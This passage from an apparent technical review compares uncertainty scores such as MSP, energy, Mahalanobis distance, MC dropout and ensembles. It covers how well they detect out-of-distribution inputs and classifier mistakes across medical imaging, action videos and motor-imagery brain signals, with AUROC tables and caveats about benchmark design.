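| MSP | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 |
| MC dropout | 55.8 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 53.0 |
| Energy | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 48.8 |

The feature-based scores had their largest lead on brain scans, probably in part because that task has only two classes, so softmax confidence depends on only one direction in feature space. ViM and Mahalanobis distance can also detect changes a stroke causes in other directions.

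The surgical videos are a clear example of overconfidence. The network's mean confidence was 79% when it identified a grasper in familiar videos, but 94% when it gave the same answer in videos of robotic surgery on pigs, which showed instruments absent from its training data. The features of these instruments clustered near those of the grasper. Scores based on logits or probabilities had an average AUROC of 34% on these videos, well below the 50% expected by chance.

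A multi-layer version of Mahalanobis distance had the highest mean AUROC, 96.1%, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading. The method set each layer's weight using examples of OOD images. It also relies on early layers, which respond to differences in colour and texture between scanners or laboratories. It did much worse on cells from a different tumour type when the scanner and laboratory were the same as in training.

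The feature-based scores were not the best on every test. For the instrument classifier, the far-OOD images showed bowel polyps and eye surgery. On these images, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 51.5%, while ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the input, had 71.8%.

On ImageNet, by contrast, scores based on logits or probabilities tended to do better. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which may produce more compact features, but they did not test this. They also did not measure how well the scores detect mistakes, so their benchmark cannot establish a trade-off between detecting mistakes and detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

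### Both tasks on the same images

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, tested 16 scores on both tasks. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then used images with these artefacts as OOD inputs. The artefacts do not change the correct diagnosis, so this is a covariate shift. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for a ResNet-18. DICE computes the logits from only the most important weights in the last layer.

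| Score | Skin, OOD | Skin, mistakes | Breast, OOD | Breast, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 49.3 | 64.0 | 55.8 | 66.3 |
| Deep ensemble, MSP | 49.9 | 64.2 | 56.0 | 66.4 |
| DICE | 68.5 | 67.8 | 58.0 | 70.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.9 | 62.1 | 77.1 | 52.7 |

On breast images, Mahalanobis distance was 21 points better than MSP at detecting annotations but 14 points worse at finding the classifier's mistakes. On skin images, it was 28 points better at detecting rulers and only 2 points worse at finding mistakes. DICE beat MSP on both tasks, but Anthony and Kamnitsas tuned it on OOD images. With another network, it was worse than MSP at finding mistakes on skin images. The test sets were small, with about 140 skin images and 55 breast images without artefacts.

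Anthony and Kamnitsas then removed each artefact by covering it with pixels from the same image. Some diagnoses were correct only when the artefact was present. Using MSP to reject uncertain predictions increased these diagnoses' share of the accepted predictions on OOD images. This weakens the argument that researchers should judge a score only by the errors it catches. By that standard, accepting a diagnosis that is right because of a ruler counts as a success, but the model may be wrong at a hospital that uses rulers differently. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend filtering with both kinds of score, which gave more reliable predictions but rejected more images.

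*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (Wong, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) used about 9,000 fetal ultrasound images to train some networks to recognise the part of the body and others to recognise the scanner. The scanner networks were better at detecting images from other hospitals, including lower-quality images from less advanced scanners in Africa. But the body-part networks' uncertainty was generally better for deciding which body-part predictions to reject, in that the remaining predictions were more accurate, because uncertainty about the scanner is a poor guide to whether a body part is hard to recognise.

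The best choice also depended on the shift. Body-part networks were best at detecting other anatomy in images from the original hospital. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing a score by its OOD detection if it will be used to monitor whether incoming data have changed, and by performance after rejection if it will be used to decide which cases to refer to a clinician.

### Dropout and ensembles on retinal scans

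Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, compared dropout, ensembles and several other methods on both tasks. Their own score, egRUE, is a weighted sum of the errors made in reconstructing the input from the classifier's internal features. The parts of the input that matter most to the prediction get more weight. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for a classifier of retinal scans. The Bayesian network learns a distribution over its weights.

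| Method | Mistakes | Known classes, other source | New retinal classes | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| egRUE | 78.6 | 96.1 | 97.7 | 100.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 75.7 | 73.9 | 49.7 | 90.0 |
| Bayesian network | 70.1 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 89.6 |
| MC dropout | 66.5 | 66.1 | 39.2 | 84.4 |
| Evidential network | 62.4 | 63.3 | 66.9 | 76.0 |

The ensemble was better than the Bayesian network at finding mistakes but 24 points worse at detecting new retinal classes. Dropout did worse than chance on these classes, although it detected chest X-rays fairly well. Dropout also did well on unseen types of bone-marrow cell, with an AUROC of 88.0%, so its weakness on new retinal classes does not apply to medical images in general.

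egRUE was the best at both tasks, but the test for mistakes may favour it. Of the 1,618 retinal scans in that test, 618 came from another source. If the classifier made more mistakes on these scans, a score could find many of the mistakes just by recognising the source, which egRUE did very well. Its advantage was much smaller on two tables of patient data to which the researchers had not added shifted inputs. Its AUROC for finding mistakes was 83.5% for lung cancer, compared with 81.4% for entropy, and both scores had 81.2% for colorectal cancer.

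### Videos

The split also appears when networks recognise human actions from video. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested networks that combine ordinary video with optical flow, which records how each part of the image moves between frames. MSP was better at finding mistakes on HMDB51, a collection of action videos, with an AUROC of 88.3% compared with 85.0% for energy. Energy was better at detecting videos from four other collections, with an average AUROC of 92.6% compared with 90.1% for MSP. The two tests probably used different networks, since the classifiers' accuracies were 86.2% in the first and 87.2% in the second.

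Energy was better than MSP at detecting OOD inputs on all four OOD collections. MSP was clearly better at finding the classifier's mistakes on three of the four training datasets, and the two were almost equal on the fourth, a collection of kitchen videos called EPIC-Kitchens.

Liu and colleagues also changed the training by swapping parts of the video and motion features and assigning some of the probability for these mixed examples to a reject class, much as OpenMix does. They also penalised the network when its combined confidence was lower than its confidence from video or motion alone. These changes raised MSP's AUROC to 92.0% for mistakes and 93.5% for unfamiliar videos. Energy was still better on unfamiliar videos, at 94.8%, so no single score was best for both tasks.

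### Brain signals

Some brain–computer interfaces record electrical activity from the scalp and classify which movement a person is imagining. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) left each of four classes out of training in turn, on three datasets, and tested whether the network could detect the missing class as unfamiliar. The table gives median AUROCs in per cent.

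| Score | BNCI2014 | Schirrmeister2017 | Stieger2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 59.7 | 73.7 | 67.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 54.2 | 58.0 | 68.6 |
| Softmax | 54.7 | 54.5 | 66.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 54.7 | 52.8 | 62.5 |
| Feature density | 51.9 | 50.4 | 48.9 |

Dropout came first in Mulder and colleagues' pairwise comparison of OOD detection across the datasets, about 7 points ahead of softmax. They also report an AUROC for the known classes, but it measures how well the network tells those classes apart, not how well a score detects the network's errors. Their results therefore do not show that dropout is the best score for both OOD detection and error detection.

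Much of dropout's lead came from Schirrmeister2017, in which people performed the movements instead of imagining them. As in the ImageNet tests of dropout, the score was predictive entropy rather than disagreement between passes. Dropout led even though the networks had only three known classes, whereas on small photographs it tended to hurt when there were few classes.

The network generally detected unfamiliar movements better for people whose known movements it classified well. On Stieger2021, the largest dataset, the rank correlation between classification and detection performance was 0.83 for dropout. But for some people, the network had an AUROC of 95% on the known movements and still did worse than chance at detecting the unfamiliar one. Developers would therefore need to test OOD detection separately for each user.

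### Noisy labels and assembled datasets

Mulder and colleagues attribute the failure of feature density to noisy signals and wrong labels, which make it hard to learn what familiar features look like. Familiar inputs can then seem as uncertain as unfamiliar ones. Noisy labels also affect tests of whether a score catches mistakes. If a classifier is always right but 5% of the test labels are wrong at random, every apparent mistake is a labelling error, and no score can be expected to find these errors better than chance. Medical labels often depend on judgement. For lung nodules, Bungert and colleagues averaged four people's malignancy ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 and counted any average above 2 as malignant.

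These studies mostly used existing datasets rather than testing systems in daily use. Researchers chose which images to include and how many would be unfamiliar. Gutbrod and colleagues, for example, kept only familiar frames with one instrument or none for their instrument classifier, but a camera in an operating theatre also records frames with several.

The number of false alarms depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs, which does not affect AUROC. Mulder and colleagues used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar signals. In a clinic, perhaps only 10 of 1,000 scans would be unfamiliar. A detector that caught nine of them while flagging 5% of the familiar scans would raise about 50 false alarms.

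Most of the studies also did not test how people respond to the scores. In the study of egRUE, five medical experts saw blood-cell images with the classifier's prediction and uncertainty score. They agreed with the prediction in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. The researchers had chosen half of these wrong predictions because they had low uncertainty, so this figure does not estimate how often clinicians would accept a wrong answer in practice.
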